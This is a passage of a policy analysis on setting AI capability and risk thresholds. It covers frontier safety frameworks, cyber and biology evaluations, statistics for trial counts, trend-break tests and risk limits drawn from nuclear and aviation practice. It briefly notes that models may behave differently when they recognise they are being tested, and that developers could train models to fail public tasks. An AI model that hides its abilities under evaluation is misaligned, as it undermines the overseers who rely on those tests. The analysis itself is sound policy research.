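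These differences had practical consequences in April 2026. OpenAI classified its model GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted access programme for trusted users. That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack that evaluators had used for both models. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyber capability, so it did not require any precautions on account of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic may still have taken precautions that the policy did not require.

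A single model could also cross OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's, or the reverse, because OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much additional harm would follow. A model that could automate attacks most defenders had already learned to stop might meet OpenAI's description without adding harm on a severe scale. If a model instead made human hackers ten times as productive but automated nothing from start to finish, Google would have good reason to say that it crosses the threshold, but it is less clear whether the model would reach High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, reads the High threshold as requiring automation and warns that AI could greatly help human attackers before then. But OpenAI wrote "including by automating", so another reader could treat automation as only one example of removing a bottleneck.

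The Critical threshold is more detailed but no easier to apply. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security research, as Critical. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the company said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A strict evaluator could still question whether Firefox and Linux count as "many" systems, and whether a model that helps researchers is working without human intervention. OpenAI presumably had other evidence for its rating, but an outsider with only the threshold's wording and these results could defend either verdict.

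Other developers have been more precise. Magic, a small AI company, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold drop in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break into critical infrastructure. This specifies the actor, the measure of uplift and the cutoff, but evaluators would still have to agree on the cost without the model. Meta described how hard a flaw must be to find in terms of the time a team of human experts would need, which was a month or more on average.

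Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring also required judgement. The companies have some excuse, since they are writing thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. Google says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

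Vague wording matters more now that the law relies on these documents. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a prosecutor would have to establish what "sufficient uplift" means before proving that a company had ignored its cyber threshold.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it was still rating models High and Critical in November.

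### How many tries does a model get?

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that any evaluator could apply. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing all 32 steps is "distinguishable from zero". Before testing, evaluators would fix the number of attempts, a budget of 100 million tokens for each attempt, and the *harness* (the software through which a model sees the network and issues commands).

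They chose zero partly because no AI model before 2026 had completed the exercise, so the first success marks a real change. People can also dispute a pass mark of 5 per cent by asking why it isn't 4 or 6, whereas the difference between never and sometimes looks like a natural boundary. They also model expected harm, but say the rule would stand without this.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
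|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, the result depends heavily on luck. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their rule on a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, a standard estimate of the range of true success rates compatible with the number of successes observed. For two successes in ten, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. They intend this to protect against acting on "a single noisy draw".

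It gives no such protection. A model with a true rate of exactly zero never succeeds, so one success is enough to rule out zero at any level of confidence. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end of the interval at about 0.25 per cent, and one in fifty puts it at about 0.05 per cent, both of which are above zero. The rule therefore amounts to asking whether the model has ever succeeded, and the answer depends heavily on how often it has tried. If its true rate is p and evaluators make n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

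1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True success rate | Triggers the rule in 10 trials | In 50 trials | In 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would therefore escape the safeguards in most ten-trial tests but in very few fifty-trial tests. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule if its true success rate is about 6.7 per cent with ten trials, or about 1.4 per cent with fifty. Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid defending a particular percentage, but whoever chooses the number of trials is also choosing a percentage, and the rule as stated does not specify how many trials to run.

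Two evaluators who follow the rule perfectly can still disagree. If each runs ten trials on a model with a true rate of 5 per cent, only one will trigger the rule in 48 per cent of cases. With fifty trials each, they disagree in only 14 per cent of cases, but each trial may use up to 100 million tokens.

The published results for the two strongest models also vary. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own documentation, give GPT-5.5 two successes in ten, but a figure of three in ten also circulates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI first reported three successes for Mythos Preview and later six. These differences don't affect the proposed rule, which requires only one success, but they would affect a rule with a higher pass mark. For example, if the lower end of the interval had to be above 5 per cent, three successes in ten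 would pass, at 6.7 per cent, but two would fail, at 2.5 per cent.

Evaluators also need to know who carries the burden of proof, because one who must show that a model is dangerous and one who must show that it is safe can draw opposite conclusions from identical results. If a model fails the exercise ten times out of ten, the evaluator has not shown that it can complete the exercise, but has not ruled it out either, because the true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, an evaluator would need to see 59 failures in a row. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls.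 The company did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

Evaluation results also depend on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite earlier research in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every time at 100 million tokens may succeed at a billion. Fixing the budget allows evaluators to agree with one another, but a wealthy criminal group could use a larger one.

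The exercise also covers only one kind of danger. Anterola and colleagues place it at the lowest level of a scale, with separate levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-protected targets without human help. They mention a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 zero-days in open-source software. An evaluator who tested each of the system's models separately might have missed this ability, because it belongs to the system as a whole.

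### The same model with different scores

Choices about the test can change a result far more than chance does. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on different test choices. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would have crossed it on two of the three figures. METR did not regard the results as robust, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough to challenge the best models.

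The choice of harness had a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but evaluators testing models' abilities in hacking or biology must also choose a harness.

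Both scores are valid because they serve different purposes. To compare two companies' models, an evaluator should use the same harness for both, since a better harness would give one model an unfair advantage. To find out what damage a model could do, the evaluator should use the best harness an attacker could build. Google recognises in its framework that outsiders may put much more effort than its own evaluators into bringing out a model's abilities, and it concludes that tests of misuse should err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

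Scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues report that the best published success rate on the full set was about 20 per cent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on part of the set, using its own harness. GPT-5.5 was also a newer model, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the test. Anterola and colleagues exclude OpenAI's version from their proposal because no outsider has reproduced it.

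Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them, so a low score does not always mean a low ability.

### Measuring help to real people

Most biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which evaluators can measure directly. They recruit volunteers, give half of them access to an AI model, and compare the two groups' success. A randomised trial published in February 2026 did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The tasks were harmless but resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models.

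Only 5.2 per cent of novices with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers combined results from the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have somewhat reduced novices' success or more than doubled it. If a law had set its threshold at a doubling, regulators could not have determined from this trial whether the models crossed it.

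A trial would have to be much larger to help. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, it would need more than 600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The original trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models had already overtaken them when the results appeared. A larger trial would take longer, so its results would be more precise but the models it tested would be even more out of date.

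Companies have also run smaller trials. Anthropic measured how much its models improved the scores of written laboratory protocols, and treated a doubling as its warning threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The second result is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold, and Anthropic published neither figure with an uncertainty interval, so nobody can be confident that Opus 4.5 was below it. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful.

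Written tests are faster and give clearer results, but they measure a different ability. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. An evaluator who relied on this test would conclude that the models had long since passed expert level, while one who relied on the laboratory trial would conclude that nobody had shown any uplift. Both could be right, since knowing how to fix a failed experiment is different from enabling a beginner to fix one.

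For this reason, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a working biological threshold. They could not find a test that covered every stage from planning to release, that evaluators outside one company had accepted, and that models had not already mastered. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, but this is of little use to evaluators without a common test. Anthropic has said that, under its own wording, it is hard to be confident whether a model passes.

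### A break in the trend

Companies also watch for AI models that speed up AI research, because faster progress would leave less time to prepare for other dangers. Writing a test for such an acceleration is hard because no one has seen one from start to finish, so all three companies look partly for a break in the trend of progress.

A model can cross OpenAI's threshold by enabling a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, probably in part because of automated research.

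Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and become three times as efficient, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that pace would mean a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Whether a model crosses the threshold then depends on how the normal rate of progress is defined. In April 2026 Anthropic defined it as the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. By July it had added a second baseline, the fastest rate it had observed over at least three generations of models without such help, and progress must now double both. Suppose the company would expect 10 points a year on some index of ability, and the fastest sustained rate was 16. Progress of 25 points a year would cross the April threshold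 of 20 but not the July threshold of 32. The new baseline is easier to verify, since evaluators can measure a past rate but can only guess at what would have happened without AI, though adding it can only make the threshold harder to cross.

Anterola and colleagues turn the companies' wording into a formula. Let C be a model's score on an index of general ability and t its release date, and compare the company's newest leading model, n, with an earlier one, m. The rate of progress is

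r = (C_n − C_m) / (t_n − t_m),

and the threshold is met if r is at least five times the baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. They chose fivefold because, if "several months" means three, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds require the same amount of additional progress. Five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year brings one and a quarter years' worth of progress, which is one year more than usual. Double the normal rate for a whole year also brings one additional year's worth. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much.

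They tried the formula on Mythos Preview, using a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic calculated. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. They used the period between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the baseline, when the score also rose by 16 points but took 357 days, or about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as in the baseline period, well short of five times.

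But it is more than double, so an evaluator who applied only the numerical part of Anthropic's definition might have thought the model was close to crossing the threshold. The definition also requires AI to be a plausible cause, and four months is much less than the year it specifies. A different baseline would also have changed the answer. Mythos Preview would have met the fivefold threshold with any baseline below 8.7 points a year, and would not have doubled the rate with any baseline above 21.8. OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, while Anthropic's earlier policy used 2018 to 2024. If progress was already speeding up, the longer period gives a lower baseline, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

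The baseline also has to stay fixed. If progress becomes 1.5 times as fast every year and evaluators compare each year with the one before, they will never see a doubling, even though progress is about five times as fast after four years. Anterola and colleagues recommend comparing against a fixed period for this reason.

A company could speed up progress by spending far more on chips, without any help from AI, and evaluators would have to decide whether that counts. Anterola and colleagues think there is a good case for acting on any large acceleration, whatever its cause, because it leaves society less time to adapt. Evaluators would also have to choose which dates to use, since a company could delay a release so that the same improvement seemed to take longer. The date when training finished would be a better measure than the release date, but outsiders often don't know it.

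### What evaluators would have to fix in advance

Two evaluators could be fairly sure of reaching the same verdict on a model if they settled the following before either began:

1. The exact version of the model, and whether they test it with its safeguards switched on.
2. The tasks, and what counts as completing one, including what to do if the model finds an unintended shortcut.
3. For tests of uplift, who the participants are, what the comparison group may use and how many people take part.
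4. The harness, the tools and the token budget.
5. The number of trials and the pass mark, chosen together.
6. Whether a doubtful result counts as crossing.
7. For trend breaks, the index, the baseline period and the dates to use.

The evaluators would also need a rule for combining their results. If a success by either one is enough, two teams running ten trials each are equivalent to one team running twenty. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would then trigger the completion rule 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single team running ten trials.

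Fixing all this creates problems. Once the tasks are public, developers can more easily train models to fail them, and models may learn the answers from published solutions. A test can also become too easy to be useful. Leading models now score about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems that was once difficult, so it no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. Regulators could publish the procedure but keep the tasks secret and replace them from time to time, but then they would need to show that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones.

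Agreement would also require preventing developers from changing a threshold after seeing a result. Google sets *alert thresholds*, which give early warning that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. If a model reaches one and Google judges that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but an outside evaluator still using the old threshold would then disagree with Google about the same model.

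Once these choices are made, evaluators could measure quite objectively whether a model meets a capability threshold, but someone would still have to decide whether a model that completes a simulated attack once in twenty attempts is dangerous enough to regulate.

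## Can a threshold be derived from an acceptable level of risk?

One way to set a capability threshold is to estimate how much harm a model at that level would do and compare it with the most harm society is prepared to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that AI companies first set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. The company then works out which capabilities would bring the risk to that level and sets capability thresholds to match. It relies mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a particular model.

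Koessler and colleagues advise companies not to apply a limit on acceptable risk directly for now, because risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability. An evaluator can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network but can only guess how many criminals would use it against real ones. If the estimates improve, they think risk thresholds should probably influence decisions more directly. Until then, a risk threshold is mainly useful for justifying the capability threshold. A company that worked back from a limit on harm could explain why it adds safeguards at a success rate of 20 per cent rather than 10.

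### Working back from the limit

The calculation usually starts from *expected harm*, which is the average harm per year over all the ways things could turn out. For one type of attack, this is the number of attempts in a year (N) times the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) times the harm from each success (h). To find out how much an AI model adds, we subtract the harm that would have happened without it:

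added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × h₀),

where 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it.

Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 1,000 times a year, 1 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. An AI model then makes the attacks easier, so criminals attempt 1,500 a year and succeed in 2 per cent of them. The expected harm rises to $300 million a year, so the model has added $200 million. If society tolerates only $100 million of added harm a year, the developer has to restrict the model or make it safer. If the limit is $1 billion, the developer can release it as it is.

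| Success rate with AI (1,500 attempts) | Added harm | Limit of $100 million | Limit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | Within | Within |
| 2% | $200 million | Over | Within |
| 5% | $650 million | Over | Within |
| 8% | $1.1 billion | Over | Over |

We can also solve the formula for the success rate at which the added harm reaches the limit. With 1,500 attempts, the added harm reaches $100 million at a success rate of about 1.3 per cent and $1 billion at about 7.3 per cent. An evaluator would then need to know which test score corresponds to that success rate against real hospitals.

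The answer also depends on how many people use the model. If it attracted enough new criminals to raise the number of attempts to 3,000, it would add $200 million even if the success rate stayed at 1 per cent. It would then exceed the lower limit, and no test of its hacking ability would reveal this.

Errors in the three quantities multiply. If each could be half or double its best guess, the expected harm with AI could be anywhere from $37.5 million to $2.4 billion. A regulator could then learn very little from the best guess of $300 million about whether the model exceeded either limit.

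### A trial run on cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used real figures to apply the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this cost among ten types of attack, from stealing passwords to disrupting critical infrastructure, and estimated how many more attacks of each type the model would cause and how often the extra attacks would succeed. They estimated that the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service.

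For a limit they used $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives about 1.5 per cent, so a developer would have to reduce exposure to the model to about 1.5 per cent of what a public release allows. They also estimated the harm under other conditions of release:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Under $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
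| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion | No |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | No |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | No |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | Yes |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Yes |

The same model can therefore be far over the limit or well under it, depending on who has access. This is an advantage of starting from risk, because a compute threshold can't account for access, and neither can a capability threshold that leaves out how the developer releases the model.

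The numbers are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues say that they chose the parameters to illustrate the method, and that nobody should use them to decide on a release without checking them independently. They assumed that vetting customers would cut exposure to the least skilled criminals to 0.1 per cent and exposure to the most sophisticated state-backed attackers to 9 per cent. If the true figures were a little over three times as high, vetted access would exceed the limit too. The 1.5 per cent also depends on the cost of cybercrime. It becomes 7.4 per cent if that cost is $100 billion a year and 0.74 per cent if it is $1 trillion.

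Some of the assumptions make the total too high. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of the model to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. If this cancelled out three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assumed that 60 per cent of attacks on large companies would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks. When they instead multiplied estimates for the separate stages of such an attack, they got 8.4 per cent. That rate would reduce the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

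Another assumption makes the total too low. The calculation counts only the additional attacks, not any help to criminals who would have attacked anyway. For ransomware against large companies, it starts from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million of harm each. The model adds 5,000 attempts with a 60 per cent success rate, which cause $12 billion of harm. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 to 60 per cent, the added harm would be $32 billion.

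California's billion-dollar limit also applies to the damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for the whole year. Of that, $19.2 billion comes from about 1.9 million successful password thefts and similar attacks costing $10,000 each, far below the legal definition of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the billion dollars only as a rough reference point, but nobody has shown that it's the right limit for the sum of many small crimes.

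The trial also failed to produce a capability threshold. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. If the limit is $1 billion, no score on that exercise is low enough to allow a public release. This calculation therefore cannot support the proposed completion-rate rule for cyber capability.

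Jackson and colleagues also want numerical cyber thresholds, partly so that regulators can tell when a model is getting close to one. They suggest calculating the risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked causes with a probability for each link. A network for phishing might connect a model's skill at writing convincing messages to the number of messages criminals send, the share of recipients who are deceived and the money lost. When there is new evidence about one link, the calculation updates the rest. Critics can then dispute a particular probability instead of the whole conclusion. But the network needs initial probabilities, and where there are no data, these come from experts' judgement.

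### Why biology gave no number

Anterola and colleagues set no biological threshold, partly because there is no accepted test. They also applied the same formula to biological weapons, but the evidence was too thin to give a number. Researchers can count cyberattacks and use the counts to correct their estimates, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three quantities in the formula are hypothetical: how many people would try, how often they would complete every stage, and how many people would die.

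An attack can be divided into stages, from planning to release, and an attacker has to complete all of them. Language models help most with the stages that depend on information. The other stages require materials, equipment and practical skill, which are still the main obstacles, although laboratory automation and AI design tools are starting to reduce them. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a stage, in which case a calculation based on a single route would underestimate the chance of success.

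Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.1 per cent chance of completing everything else. The chance of success is 0.05 per cent, and a model that made the planning perfect would raise it to 0.1 per cent. If one group tries each year and a successful attack would kill a million people, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,000 a year. If the chance of completing the other stages is 0.01 per cent instead, they rise from 50 to 100. The model would therefore exceed a limit of 200 additional deaths a year under the first estimate but not the second, and experts who disagree about which estimate is right have no record of past attacks that could settle the question.

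Anterola and colleagues describe a possible threshold for when better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates across many scenarios. The model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of those scenarios, it multiplied the chance of success by more than a ratio fixed in advance, such as two. The increase would also have to come mainly from the practical stages. These estimates don't yet exist in a form that several companies accept.

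### What regulators of reactors and aircraft knew

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe damage to the core. According to Koessler and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour.

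The aviation limit came partly from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, and divided by a hundred to get a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each. The hundred was a convenient assumption, and regulators made a value judgement when they decided that past safety was good enough.

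Engineers cannot confirm a limit this low by counting aircraft crashes, so they test individual parts, such as pumps, valves and sensors, until they know how often each fails, and then calculate how often several would fail together. They can also compare the result with experience. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is at least one for every 4,000 years of operation, more than the American benchmark allows. The reactors differed too much for this to be a precise test, but it is enough to detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

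AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If an event has not occurred in n independent years of operation, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. To show from experience alone that an AI model has less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, a developer would need about 30,000 model-years without one. Models become obsolete long before that, and an old model's record may not apply to its successor.

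An OECD.AI article with the same title as Koessler and colleagues' paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against the analogy with nuclear power and aviation. It reports that participants in discussions linked to the AI Action Summit pointed out how hard it would be to set similar thresholds for AI. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents, which may not work for AI if the first serious accident is irreversible. Past failure rates are also a poorer guide to misuse than to mechanical failure, because criminals who find a weakness in a model's safeguards will keep exploiting it.

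### Choices that remain after the calculation

Better data would narrow the range of estimates, but someone would still have to decide which harms to count. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, mainly because these are hard to measure. A company that has lost its most valuable designs might reasonably think the estimate omits the most important harm.

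A single limit covering both deaths and financial damage also needs a common scale. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. If the two are equally bad, each death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework used more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion, which works out at $10 million per death. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Taking this as 2,000 people or $200 billion gives $100 million per person. The drafters probably did not mean to assign a dollar value to a life, but calculating a single risk threshold from these definitions would give answers that differed by up to tenfold.

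Expected harm also treats a certain loss of $100 million as equal to a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer with plenty of reserves may be indifferent between the two, but a government may consider the second much worse because the larger loss could overwhelm hospitals or banks. British safety regulators have a separate guideline for large accidents, under which they regard the risk of one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that would kill exactly 50 people causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, far fewer than many ordinary activities cause.

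Benefits are just as hard to fit into a limit. A model that adds $200 million of harm might also help researchers develop a drug that saves thousands of lives. A fixed limit of $100 million would still require the developer to restrict it. If regulators subtract benefits from harms, the developer could release it, but the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. A patient who gets the new drug and a hospital that loses its records to an attacker could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether releasing the model was fair. Regulators again have to weigh misses against false alarms, but they also have to consider who bears each.

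### Whose model caused the harm?

Regulators also have to choose between limiting the total harm from a model and limiting its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to a world where other AI systems already exist. Koessler and colleagues note that the right baseline for marginal risk is unclear.

Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and criminals who use them do an extra $1 billion of harm a year. If any one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no harm, although the five together add $1 billion. If regulators instead compare each model with a world without AI, they could hold every company responsible for harm that it cannot prevent by acting alone.

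Several companies wrote marginal risk into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them take rivals' practices into account. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its own requirements if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. These clauses are reasonable for each company individually, but if every company uses the others' models as an excuse, none has to act.

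Aviation regulators avoided this by setting a total and dividing it among the possible failures. AI regulators could set a limit of $1 billion for the whole industry and allow each of five companies $200 million. They would then need a rule for newcomers. If a sixth company received the same allowance, the total would rise to $1.2 billion. If the total stayed fixed, each of the first five would have to cut its share to about $167 million, perhaps by restricting models it had already released.

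### How much risk do companies and the public accept?

In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Most described the outcomes they wanted to avoid, with varying precision. Meta did this best, listing catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google said its thresholds for misaligned models were exploratory and attached no acceptable level of risk to them. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since.

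A company cannot decide when to stop without setting an acceptable probability of harm as well as a severity. OpenAI described a harm it considered severe but did not say whether it would accept a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of it. Since no developer can reduce the chance to zero, each implicitly accepts some probability whenever it releases a model, and outsiders cannot check whether that probability has risen from one model to the next.

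The companies also said almost nothing about how they chose the level of risk to tolerate. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly all of them zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on this. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. A company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to set the limit too high.

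Regulators could ask the public how much risk is acceptable. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Research on older technologies suggests that people have no single tolerance for risk that a survey could find. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their participants, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses, wanted many existing technologies to be safer, so regulators who inferred the public's tolerance from current accident rates would have allowed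 more risk than these participants found acceptable.

British safety regulators allow for some of this difference. They treat a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the limit for workers, and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. An AI model can put both kinds of people at risk. A programmer who uses it every day has chosen to and benefits from it, while someone who catches a disease engineered with its help may never have heard of it. Even if a survey measured both people's tolerance perfectly, regulators would still have to decide how much the programmer's answer should count.

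## Is it better to set the line by developer, reach or rank?

Legislators who can't measure a model's danger and distrust training compute as a substitute could instead regulate the largest developers, the most widely used models, or whichever models are ahead of the rest.

### Regulating the company

The American states already set the line partly by developer, reserving their heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a good sign that a company can afford auditors, but it is a poor measure of what its models can do. A start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money on training but sells nothing would fall below the threshold.

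Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using spending instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year, so it would include the start-up. They offer the figure only as an illustration and don't argue for it over $500 million or $2 billion.

People who favor regulating companies argue mainly that many dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, and no test of a model would reveal either. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one is a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge about pathogens, and the other is much weaker but was trained on dangerous biological data. A compute threshold might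 cover the first but not the second.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it is made. They regulate many financial firms as a whole, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers keep altering their models, so a law that applies to each new model has to define "new", while a law that applies to the company can require regular reports on everything it is training, storing or running. A spending threshold also avoids the problem that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if their duties began when they found one.

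These are strong arguments for company-wide duties, but weaker ones for using a company's size to decide which companies have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. The case for a spending threshold therefore rests mostly on their expectation that the leading companies (they count five to ten in the United States) will change much more slowly than the leading models.

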